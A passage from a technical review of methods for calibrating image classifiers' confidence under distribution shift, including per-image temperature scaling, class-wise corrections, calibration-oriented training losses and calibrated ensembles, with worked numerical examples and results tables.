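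1. Train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses the features into a short code z and learns to rebuild them from it. The training pushes the codes of each class towards a normal distribution with its own centre and spread.
2. For a new image, compute the log-density of its code under each of the K class distributions.
3. Feed these K numbers to another small network, g, which returns the temperature.

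The formula is

T(x) = g(log p(z | class 1), …, log p(z | class K))

An image near the centre of the "dog" group has a high density under one class, which suggests it is easy to classify. Joy and colleagues plotted the codes of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs and found that the misclassified images lay far from the group centres.

Both small networks train together on labelled ID images held out from the classifier's training. Their loss is the sum of the autoencoder's loss and the negative log-likelihood of the scaled probabilities. Training takes less than a minute on one graphics card for most datasets. Because the small networks work on features instead of pixels, they add little computing time per image.

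The table shows the average ECE that Joy and colleagues reported for networks trained with the usual loss. WideResNet is a ResNet with more filters in each layer.

| Test images | Network | No scaling | Temperature scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet | 15.7% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
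| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | WideResNet | 18.6% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50 | 24.3% | 11.8% | 11.7% |

On corrupted images, three of the four gains are 0.2 points or less. The fourth is 1.9 points, about the same as the standard deviation between training runs. However, Joy and colleagues also tried ensembles and networks trained on the Brier score, and the adaptive method had the lower ECE in all 12 comparisons on corrupted images, by 0.9 points on average.

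Extra data cannot explain these gains, since both methods use the same kind of labelled ID images. The average adaptive temperature was similar to the standard one, so on clean images the gain comes from how the temperature varies from image to image. The objective may be a confounder, because Joy and colleagues chose the single temperature by minimising ECE, not negative log-likelihood.

The new order of the images helped slightly with rejection, in which the classifier declines to label the images it is least confident about. Joy and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of images rejected and measured the area under the curve, where 100 is perfect. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the area was 94.0 without scaling, 93.6 with the single temperature and 94.0 with the adaptive one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the three values were 79.8, 79.6 and 81.3.

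### Density-aware calibration

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measure how far an image lies from the training images. A network has seen few examples like a distant image, so its prediction there deserves less confidence. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network, and store their normalised feature vectors at several layers, typically one for each block of the network.
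2. For a new image, find the distance sₗ from its feature vector at layer l to the k-th nearest stored vector.
3. Combine the distances into a temperature.
4. Divide the logits by this temperature, then apply an ordinary method, such as temperature scaling, to the result.

The formula in step 3 is

T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

The weights w₁ to w_L cannot be negative, so a greater distance never lowers an image's temperature. For example, with one layer and weights w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 2, an image at distance 0.4 gets a temperature of 1.6, and one at distance 0.9 gets 2.6.

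Tomani and colleagues fit the weights by minimising the squared error of the probability vector on the same labelled ID calibration set that temperature scaling uses. The method needs no shifted or unrelated images, but it needs training images. For CIFAR-10, they store features for the whole training set and use k = 50. For ImageNet, they store features for 1% of the training set, about 12,800 images, and use k = 10.

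For a DenseNet-169 on ImageNet, fitting DAC took 826 seconds, against 149 for ensemble temperature scaling. Each prediction took 37.1 milliseconds instead of 34.1.

The table gives the ECE averaged over clean images and five severities of 18 corruptions, for 8 of the 12 networks in the study.

| Dataset | Network | No scaling | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
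| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 19.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 23.8% | 8.80% | 8.77% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-169 | 13.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Xception | 30.5% | 8.81% | 8.79% |
| ImageNet | BiT | 11.7% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

DAC lowered the average error for all 12 networks, but for half of them the reduction was about 0.6 points or less. The largest reductions were 5.1 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 for BiT. For ViT-Base, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse, and DAC only brought it back to its original level. Among the proper scores, the average Brier score fell or stayed the same for every network, while the negative log-likelihood improved for nine and got slightly worse for three.

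Tomani and colleagues report that, on clean images, adding DAC to temperature scaling changed ECE by between −0.42 and +0.47 points across six networks. Adding DAC therefore did little harm to calibration on these images, unlike using a single temperature fitted on noisy images.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, helps show where the gain comes from. Without any distances, only w₀ remains and DAC reduces to ordinary temperature scaling. Distances between logit vectors helped, and distances at hidden layers helped considerably more. Using every layer was not always better than using only some, probably because the extra weights overfit. The gain thus comes from the stored features of familiar images, which temperature scaling cannot use.

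DAC also improved the ranking of images by confidence when the test included unknown classes. Tomani and colleagues mixed ImageNet images with ObjectNet images from 200 other classes and measured how well confidence separated the two groups. DAC raised the AUROC from 78.5% to 82.8% for BiT, but by less than one point for the other five ImageNet networks. This test doesn't show how well DAC ranks right and wrong predictions on foggy photographs of known objects.

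### Energy-based calibration

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use only the logits. Their signal is the free energy,

F(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

which is low when the logits are large. The cat photograph from the beginning, with logits 4, 2 and 1, has an energy of −4.17. Adding 10 to each logit would lower the energy to −14.17 but leave all three probabilities unchanged. The energy therefore contains information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax discards.

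Energy-based calibration (EBS) turns this signal into a temperature as follows:

1. Fit a standard temperature T₀ on labelled ID images.
2. Compute the energy of every ID calibration image and of a small set of unrelated images, such as house numbers or textures.
3. Fit one normal curve, P_right, to the energies of the correct predictions, and another, P_wrong, to those of the incorrect ones. Every unrelated image counts as incorrect.
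4. Choose two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, that minimise the squared error of the scaled probabilities on all these images.

The temperature is

T(x) = T₀ − θ₁ · P_right(F(x)) + θ₂ · P_wrong(F(x))

In step 4 of the algorithm, as Roschewitz and colleagues restate it, the target for an unrelated image is a vector of zeros. Probabilities must add up to one, so the squared error against zeros is lowest when all classes have the same probability. Minimizing this error therefore raises the temperatures of unrelated images.

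Suppose T₀ is 1.5, both θ's are 2.5, and the curves have centres at −15 for right predictions and −9 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 2. An image with energy −15 gets a temperature of 1.0, and one with energy −9 gets 2.0. But an image with energy 0 gets 1.5, the same as T₀, because it is so far from both centres that both densities are almost zero. The correction can thus disappear for the most unusual images. The formula also doesn't guarantee a positive temperature, so an implementation should set a minimum.

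Kim and Kwon used 5,000 labelled ID images and 100 unrelated images for CIFAR-10, 5,000 and 400 for CIFAR-100, and 12,500 and 3,500 for ImageNet. Once the network has computed the logits, EBS adds negligible computation, just one sum of exponentials and two normal densities per image. It stores no training features.

The table shows their ECE results averaged over four networks for each CIFAR dataset and two for ImageNet. Each result covers clean images and all five severities of 19 corruptions.

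| Dataset | No scaling | Temperature scaling | EBS without unrelated images | EBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.1% | 9.7% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.3% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet | 7.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.1% |

The fourth column shows what the formula achieves with the same data as temperature scaling. It accounts for 79% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, 67% on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet, where the whole 0.4-point gain required the unrelated images. Without them, the ImageNet results for both networks match those of temperature scaling to two decimal places, which suggests fitting set both corrections to almost zero.

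Kim and Kwon leave out a useful comparison, a single temperature fitted on the ID and unrelated images together. Roschewitz and colleagues later included it in their tests on natural shifts, where it did at least as well as EBS. The kind of unrelated image made little difference in Kim and Kwon's tests, where switching between house numbers and textures changed the average ECE by less than 0.2 points.

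Kim and Kwon report that EBS beat the other methods for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at every corruption severity above 0. For clean images (severity 0), they claim only that it improved on the unscaled network.

The gains were much larger on other shifted versions of ImageNet. Compared with temperature scaling, EBS lowered the average ECE of four networks from 21.2% to 11.8% on ImageNet-R, from 30.1% to 21.0% on ImageNet-A, and from 21.6% to 13.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Kim and Kwon don't report results for EBS without unrelated images on these sets, so the gains may come from the formula, the extra images or both. Raising the temperature for every image would also lower ECE on these sets, because standard temperature scaling leaves the networks so overconfident.

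Combining energy and distance reduced calibration error in only one of three tests. Adding DAC to EBS lowered ECE from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100-C, but raised it from 6.0% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 5.0% to 5.7% on ImageNet-C. The absolute values may be unreliable, because in the CIFAR-100-C test ensemble temperature scaling has an ECE of 22.2% for VGG19, compared with 12.0% for the same network in the main results. The main average includes clean images, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

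### When the signal misleads

All three methods treat unusual images as uncertain, but an unusual image can still be easy to classify. For example, a new scanner might add a wide border that doesn't affect the network's predictions. Suppose these images have the same margin and accuracy as the clean images in the two-camera example, but the border makes them look as strange as images from the worse camera. The rule then gives them a temperature of 3.54, which makes the network 14 points underconfident on them.

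The opposite failure is more dangerous. If a network mistakes wolves for dogs, a wolf's features may lie in the middle of the dog group, close to many training images, and have a typical energy. Suppose the margin is 4 but only 60% of such predictions are right. A temperature of 1.82 gives them a confidence of 0.90, which is 30 points too high, so an expert who checks only the least confident predictions will not see them.

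A change in class proportions can also leave the signals almost unchanged. When disease becomes rarer among a clinic's patients, the correct probability of disease for each X-ray falls, but the X-ray looks the same. Its distance, density and energy stay the same, so its temperature does too.

Joy and colleagues found that their method partly failed on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder test set with the same ten classes. It gave high temperatures to both right and wrong predictions, whereas on ordinary CIFAR-10 images it gave higher temperatures to the wrong ones. ECE for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.1 was still lower than with the single temperature (3.7% versus 4.6%), but rejecting doubtful cases requires a signal that separates right from wrong predictions within the new set.

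Even when a method correctly raises the temperature for a shifted image, it may raise it by the wrong amount. Adaptive temperature scaling and DAC learn from clean images how much to raise the temperature, then apply the same rule to images much more unusual than any in the calibration set. Tomani and colleagues found that a larger clean calibration set improved DAC on clean images but made it worse at the highest severity of corruption. EBS uses unrelated images, such as textures, during fitting, but these have no correct class, so they can't be used to measure how often the network correctly classifies a foggy photo of a dog.

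Engineers can check for these failures with 300 labelled images from the new domain. They can sort the images by predicted temperature, divide them into three equal groups, and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each. When accuracy is near 70%, chance moves a group's measured accuracy by about 5 points. If the group with the highest temperatures is underconfident by much more than that, the rule is reacting to harmless differences. If the group with the lowest temperatures is clearly overconfident, the network is making mistakes on images that look ordinary.

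## Methods that can change the predicted class or the model

Temperature methods cannot reduce accuracy because they never change the predicted class. The common claim that better calibration reduces accuracy may still apply to methods that change more than the confidence.

| What the method changes | Examples | Possible effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One positive factor for all of an image's logits | Temperature scaling, one temperature per image | None |
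| Each class's probability separately | Vector scaling, matrix scaling, one-versus-rest isotonic regression | Up or down |
| The network's weights | Label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, AvUC loss, frequency-aware gradient rectification | Up or down |
| The number of networks | Ensembles | Usually up |

### Corrections for each class

Vector scaling replaces each logit zₖ with wₖzₖ + bₖ, so with K classes it fits K multipliers and K offsets. Matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones and fits K² + K parameters.

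Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.6 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax probabilities are 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, so it predicts "cat". Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated for training data in which the three classes are equally common, but the classifier is now used at a shelter where 60% of the animals are dogs, 20% are cats and 20% are foxes. Dogs are 1.8 times as common as in training, and cats and foxes are 0.6 times as common. The right correction leaves the multipliers at 1 and sets each class's offset to the logarithm of its ratio, which is log 1.8 for dogs and log 0.6 for cats and foxes.

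| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Original probability | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Offset | −0.51 | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| Corrected logit | 1.49 | 2.19 | −0.51 |
| Corrected probability | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The prediction changes to "dog". If each class still looks the same, 64% of such photographs at the shelter show dogs and 32% show cats, so the correction doubles accuracy on them, which no temperature can do. But if the class mix has not changed, 55% of these photographs show cats, and the same offsets lower accuracy from 55% to 37%.

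Engineers who don't know the class proportions can fit the offsets by negative log-likelihood. Its derivative with respect to bₖ is the average of pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for images of class k and 0 for others. At the best offsets this is zero for every class, so

average of pₖ = share of class k in the calibration set.

The offsets therefore reflect the class mix of the images used to fit them. They can correct label shift if fitted on labelled target images, but fitting them on ID images reinforces the old class mix, and the fit gives no sign that the mix has changed.

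Chance also affects them. If the probabilities are roughly calibrated, the fitted offset for one class has a standard deviation of about

1 / √(n · average of pₖ(1 − pₖ))

With 5,000 calibration images, three classes and an average of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.04. With 25,000 images and 1,000 classes, the average might be 0.0003, and the standard deviation rises to 0.37. The difference between two such offsets then has a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is more than the cat's lead of 0.4 over the dog, so chance alone can change a prediction this close.

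Matrix scaling is more prone to overfitting. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues where it raised ECE to 25%, it had 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. Similarly, in CalArena, vector scaling raised accuracy on datasets that mostly have few classes and slightly lowered it on ImageNet.

One-versus-rest isotonic regression fits a separate rising step function for each class, treating it as a two-class problem. For "dog", it fits the function using the dog probability of every calibration image and whether the image shows a dog. It then applies each function to its own class's probability and divides the results by their sum. For example, if an image has probabilities of 0.45 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.15 for a third class, the functions might turn them into 0.36, 0.48 and 0.12. Dividing by their sum, 0.96, gives 0.375, 0.50 and 0.125, so the prediction changes from "cat"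 to "dog". The order of classes within an image can change because each class has its own function, even though each function keeps the order of images within its class.

This flip helps if the network assigns too high a probability to cats. With 25 calibration images per class, however, the top steps of a function may be fitted to only a few images. Isotonic regression lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point both in CalArena and in the comparison by Chidambaram and Ge.

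### Moving the boundary of a detector

A detector of AI-generated images has only two classes, real and fake, so adding a single offset to its logit can change its predictions. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that detectors often classify fake images as real when they come from generators that were not in the training data. These images have lower logits than fakes from the training generators, and many of their logits fall below zero, where the prediction becomes "real".

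Let f(x) be the detector's logit for "fake", and assume that the real images have not changed. Bayes' theorem then gives the correct logit on the new data:

f(x) + log [ P_new(x | fake) / P_old(x | fake) ] + log [ new odds of fake / old odds of fake ]

The last term is the correction for label shift, which is −2.2 in the earlier X-ray example. The middle term describes the change in how fakes look, and it normally differs from image to image. Yang and colleagues assume that it is about the same for all new fakes, in which case subtracting one number α from every logit corrects both changes.

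This assumption is very restrictive if it must hold exactly. Both distributions must sum to one, so the ratio can be constant only if the new fakes are a random draw from some part of the old ones, which images from a new generator are not. The accuracy gains require only that new fakes still score higher than real images on average, so that some lower threshold separates the two well.

The supervised version fits a smooth curve to the logits of each class, using 100 labelled images from the new data, and chooses the α that minimises the sum of the two error rates. The unsupervised version sets α to essentially the mean of all the logits. For example, if real images have logits around −6, new fakes have logits around −1, and there are equal numbers of each, the mean is −3.5, halfway between the groups. The correction then raises the fake probability of a fake with a logit of −2 from 0.12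 to 0.82.

Yang and colleagues applied both versions to nine detectors and tested them on images from 16 generators. Average accuracy rose for every detector, by 1.6 to 10.1 points with labels and by 0.9 to 7.8 without. RINE, one of the stronger detectors, rose from 86.8% to 94.6% with labels and 93.8% without. The correction also helped on compressed images. Mild JPEG compression cut the accuracy of AIDE, the most accurate detector on the original images, to 65.9%, and the correction with labels raised it to 79.4%.

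The unlabelled version sometimes lowered accuracy. On images from the generator VQDM, one detector's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 40.1% and another's from 49.9% to 34.9%. A detector with 50% accuracy on balanced data may be classifying every image as real. If it gives fakes lower logits than real images, moving the threshold between the two groups makes most predictions wrong. On Chameleon, a set of fakes that people had mistaken for photographs, the unlabelled version lowered the accuracy of three of the nine detectors, one of them by 5.4 points.

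The two main benchmarks contain equal numbers of real and fake images, which suits the unlabelled version. If only 10% of the images in the example were fake, the mean logit would be −5.5, close to the centre of the real images' logits, and the detector would label a large share of the real images as fake. The method would fail under strong label shift, one of the two changes the formula is meant to correct.

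These results concern accuracy, despite the word "calibrated" in the title. The supervised α minimises classification errors, and a well-placed threshold does not guarantee that predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The study provides good evidence that a correction that changes the predicted class can raise accuracy on shifted images, but little evidence about ECE.

### Training losses that lower confidence

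Developers can change the loss they use to train a network instead of correcting the network afterward. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood of the training labels, so it always falls as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer.

Label smoothing takes a small amount from the true class's target of 1 and divides it equally among all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the targets are 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network predicts these probabilities, which happens when the true class's logit is log(0.955 / 0.005) = 5.25 higher than each of the others, and a larger gap raises the loss.

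Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions by subtracting λ times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the cross-entropy loss. If the wrong classes share their probability equally, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit lead is 1/(λp), where p is its probability. With λ = 0.1, this gives a lead of about 10 and a confidence of 0.9996, so this setting limits confidence far less than the label smoothing above.

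Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. With γ = 3, the loss is reduced to an eighth at p = 0.5 and a thousandth at p = 0.9, so training does little to make good predictions more confident. Focal loss is not a proper score, so minimizing it can give the wrong confidence. For example, suppose there are two classes and the network cannot distinguish between the images in a group, 90% of which belong to one class. With γ = 3, the loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 0.65 rather than 0.9. This underconfidence counteracts the overconfidence that networks acquire by overfitting their training images, but the two may not cancel.

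### Lost refinement

All three losses lower confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) asked whether this makes correct predictions harder to tell from incorrect ones. They measured this separation, called refinement, by the AUROC between the two groups. They also tested mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels.

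The next table gives their results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set collected in the same way, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2.

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | CIFAR-10.2: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ImageNet-V2: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.7% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 83.4% | 63.2% | 8.1% | 85.0% |
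| Label smoothing | 94.1% | 3.9% | 76.0% | 81.2% | 11.3% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 3.6% | 83.7% |
| Entropy regularisation | 93.9% | 4.3% | 88.3% | 80.6% | 15.6% | 81.9% | 63.2% | 4.5% | 85.3% |
| Focal loss | 93.6% | 3.5% | 84.5% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 77.7% | 61.8% | 4.8% | 83.1% |
| Mixup | 94.0% | 3.8% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 9.8% | 80.3% | 64.2% | 5.5% | 84.8% |

Every alternative lowered ECE on both shifted sets, and only focal loss on ImageNet-V2 clearly lowered accuracy. The main drawback was worse refinement, meaning that confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones less well. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one in about 9% of pairs with ordinary training and 24% with label smoothing. Label smoothing slightly raised accuracy and lowered ECE, but it made confidence less useful for deciding which images to send to an expert.

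Label smoothing improved the CIFAR-10 network's Brier score from 0.109 to 0.105, even though it ranked the errors worse. The score covers the full probability vector, so on a test with 94% accuracy, gains on other parts of the vector can outweigh a worse ranking of the few errors.

Label smoothing probably damages the ranking because it pulls every training image towards the same confidence. An easy cat and a barely recognisable one both have a target of 0.955. The harm was smaller on ImageNet, where AUROC fell by 1.6 points on the ordinary test images and 1.3 on ImageNet-V2. Entropy regularisation slightly raised AUROC on ImageNet-V2. Singh and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the difference, since their ordinary networks correctly classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 78% of the ImageNet ones.

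On familiar ImageNet images, label smoothing raised ECE from 3.4% to 5.9% and focal loss raised it to 8.2%, but both lowered it on ImageNet-V2. These networks were probably underconfident on familiar images, so their confidence was closer to their accuracy when accuracy fell.

Singh and colleagues also derive a formula linking ECE to AUROC, but they confuse two kinds of accuracy. If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus the share of correct predictions. They replace that share with the average accuracy on a different task, separating right predictions from wrong ones by a confidence threshold. For a classifier with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, they would use 0.5 instead of 0.8. The formula therefore doesn't prove that better refinement lowers ECE. The measured losses of refinement don't depend on the formula.

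The main comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which could have lowered the ordinary network's ECE without retraining it.

### Training with the AvUC loss

Because the AvUC loss treats right and wrong predictions differently, it could in principle improve calibration and refinement together. Krishnan and Tickoo add it to the usual training loss:

total loss = usual loss + β · AvUC loss

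The weight β sets how much the second term counts. Training uses only the usual loss for the first few epochs (passes through the training images). The certainty threshold is then set by the same rule as in AvUTS, but on the training images. The main version of the method trains a Bayesian network and computes the loss from its averaged predictions.

The loss is designed to maintain or improve accuracy, and nothing in it requires accuracy to fall. But its only examples of errors come from the training images. Once the network classifies almost all of those correctly, the loss mainly rewards more certainty. It may therefore matter most at the start of training, when errors are common.

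### Frequency-aware gradient rectification

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, combine several of these ideas. They start from the view that networks rely on fine texture, which a change of camera or weather easily alters, and then make confident mistakes when it changes. Their method (FGR) removes fine detail from some training images and tries to protect ID calibration while doing so:

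1. Train the network as usual for the first 200 of 350 epochs.
2. In each later epoch, pick 5% of the training images at random and filter them. The filter splits each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds most of the fine ones away.
3. Compute the gradient of the main loss, a variant of focal loss, on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered images. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises with each weight, and training moves the weights the opposite way.
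4. Compute the gradient of the soft-binned ECE on unfiltered training images only.
5. If the two gradients conflict, remove the conflicting part of the first before updating the weights.

Two gradients g (main) and c (calibration) conflict when their dot product is negative. The method then replaces g with

g − (g·c / ‖c‖²) · c

For a network with two weights, let g = (3, 1) and c = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a small step of size η against g would raise the calibration loss by about 2η. The formula gives (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), whose dot product with c is zero, so a step against it leaves the calibration loss unchanged, apart from an error that shrinks with η².

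Zhang and colleagues call this rule a hard constraint on ID calibration, but it applies only to small steps and to training images. The network classifies nearly all of its CIFAR training images correctly, so the soft ECE on them is low only when confidence is close to 1. The rule probably works by stopping the filter and the focal loss from lowering confidence too far.

Their ablation on a ResNet-50 is consistent with this interpretation. With the filter alone, ECE was 11.5% on clean CIFAR-10 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10-C. With the gradient rule alone, it was 2.2% and 18.6%. With both, it was 0.7% and 6.8%.

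Unlike Singh and colleagues, they report ECE with and without temperature scaling. The table shows results for a DenseNet-121. The shifted values are averages over 15 corruptions at five severities. "Dual focal loss" refers to FGR's main loss used alone. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image.

| Dataset | Training | ID ECE | ID ECE with TS | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE | Shifted ECE with TS |
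|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 4.6% | 1.8% | 74.1% | 23.5% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | – | – | 73.7% | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 1.2% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual focal loss | 1.2% | 0.7% | 70.2% | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | – | – | 82.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGR | 1.0% | 0.6% | 75.1% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
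| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 19.0% | 3.6% | 48.4% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | – | – | 51.4% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 2.9% | 1.4% | 49.4% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dual focal loss | 2.0% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AugMix | – | – | 59.9% | 16.1% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGR | 3.3% | 3.3% | 52.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

Without temperature scaling, every alternative was far better calibrated than cross-entropy on shifted images. Label smoothing loses this advantage in the fairer comparison, against cross-entropy with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100-C, label smoothing had an ECE of 19.5% alone and 16.2% with temperature scaling, compared with 13.3% for cross-entropy with temperature scaling. On a ResNet-50, however, label smoothing with temperature scaling matched cross-entropy on CIFAR-10-C and was 3.4 points better on CIFAR-100-C.

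Temperature scaling worsened calibration on CIFAR-10-C for three of the methods, probably because the networks were slightly underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature fell below 1. Anyone who trains with such a loss should check the fitted temperature before using it under shift.

FGR had clearly lower ECE than cross-entropy with temperature scaling, at 9.0% against 17.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 8.5% against 13.3% on CIFAR-100-C, and its accuracy was also higher. But its filter uses the rounding tables of the JPEG format, and JPEG compression is one of the 15 test corruptions, so the network trained on something close to one of its tests. AugMix with temperature scaling had about the same ECE as FGR or lower and was seven points more accurate, but on wildlife photographs its accuracy was only 49%, against 78% for ordinary training.

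On natural shifts, FGR's advantage over temperature scaling was smaller and less consistent. With one of the four Office-Home styles held out, ECE on that style was 15.1% for cross-entropy with temperature scaling, 20.4% for FGR alone and 13.9% for FGR with temperature scaling. Accuracy was 34% in all three cases. On the wildlife photographs, FGR alone had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with temperature scaling (2.6% against 3.6%), but also lower accuracy (75.2% against 77.5%). The validation images used to fit the temperature there were probably shifted too, since FGR's accuracy was lower on them (63.6%) than on the test images. This may have made the temperature baseline stronger than if it had been fitted only on ID data.

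Zhang and colleagues also replaced the soft ECE with other calibration losses. With a soft version of AvUC, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 6.5% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly better than the 6.9% with soft ECE. But on clean images its ECE was 6.1%, compared with 0.9% with soft ECE and 4.2% with ordinary training. This agrees with the earlier finding that the AvUC loss isn't necessarily lowest where confidence equals accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same with either loss.

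### When accuracy stays level and when it falls

These experiments contradict the claim that lowering ECE must reduce accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 95.3% with cross-entropy and 95.1% with FGR. On CIFAR-100, it was 78.0% and 77.8%. Three transformers trained with FGR had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10.

The same three networks on tissue slides from different hospitals show that accuracy can also fall. None of these results uses temperature scaling.

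| Network | ID accuracy: cross-entropy | FGR | Shifted accuracy: cross-entropy | FGR | Shifted ECE: cross-entropy | FGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 92.3% | 84.6% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 16.3% | 10.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | 94.2% | 90.7% | 82.7% | 91.5% | 16.0% | 8.2% |
| DeiT-Small | 88.1% | 85.6% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 18.3% | 9.0% |

Shifted ECE fell by six to nine points for all three networks, but ID accuracy also fell for all three. Shifted accuracy fell by six points for one network and rose by nine for another. The main loss function seems responsible for ViT-Small's lower accuracy, because dual focal loss alone gave even lower accuracy, 80.9% on ID images and 72.9% on shifted ones. A hospital that compared only ECE would have replaced the ViT with a less accurate one.

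Changing the training loss also takes longer than fitting a temperature. FGR lengthened training by about 18%, from 1.6 hours to 1.9 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. A faster version trains an ordinary network first and then retrains only its last layer, which took 0.3 hours and worked about as well on corrupted images.

### Averaging calibrated networks

An ensemble can raise accuracy because its members make different mistakes. The ensembles of Ovadia and colleagues improved both accuracy and calibration under shift, but required training and running ten networks. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses only two networks, chosen to differ. One is trained in the ordinary way, and the other, the robust network, is trained to rely less on clues that hold only in the training data, such as a typical background. The robust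 network is usually more accurate on shifted images and less accurate on familiar ones.

The method has two steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature for each network on labelled ID images, using Acc-T, which matches mean confidence to accuracy.
2. For each new image, average the two networks' scaled probabilities.

The first step changes neither network's predicted class, but it can change the ensemble's. Suppose the ordinary network gives a photograph 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", while the robust one gives 0.10 and 0.90. The averages are 0.545 and 0.455, so the ensemble predicts "cat". If the ordinary network is overconfident and calibration changes its probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, while the robust network's stay the same, the averages become 0.45 and 0.55, and the ensemble predicts "dog". Without calibration, when the two networks disagree, the ensemble would usually predict the more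 overconfident network's class, whether or not that network was more likely to be right.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 11 natural shifts. These are the average accuracies.

| Model | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust network | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble was more accurate than either network on both kinds of data, without using any images from the new domain. It also beat earlier methods that train on unlabelled images.

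The result depends on whether the clues that the ordinary network relies on disappear or point to the wrong class. One dataset has black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the shifted test. A network that recognises bears by the sloth bear's shaggy mane has no mane to detect on a polar bear, so its confidence is low and the robust network largely determines the ensemble's prediction. If the clues instead point to the wrong class, the ordinary network is confidently wrong and lowers the ensemble's accuracy. On three shifts that researchers had built to have such misleading clues, the ensemble's accuracy was between those of its two members.

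The ensemble can be more accurate and still be miscalibrated on shifted images. Both temperatures are fitted on ID data, and Kumar and colleagues found that the separate networks usually stayed very miscalibrated under shift. Averaging the two networks' predictions should improve calibration if they disagree more often on unusual images.

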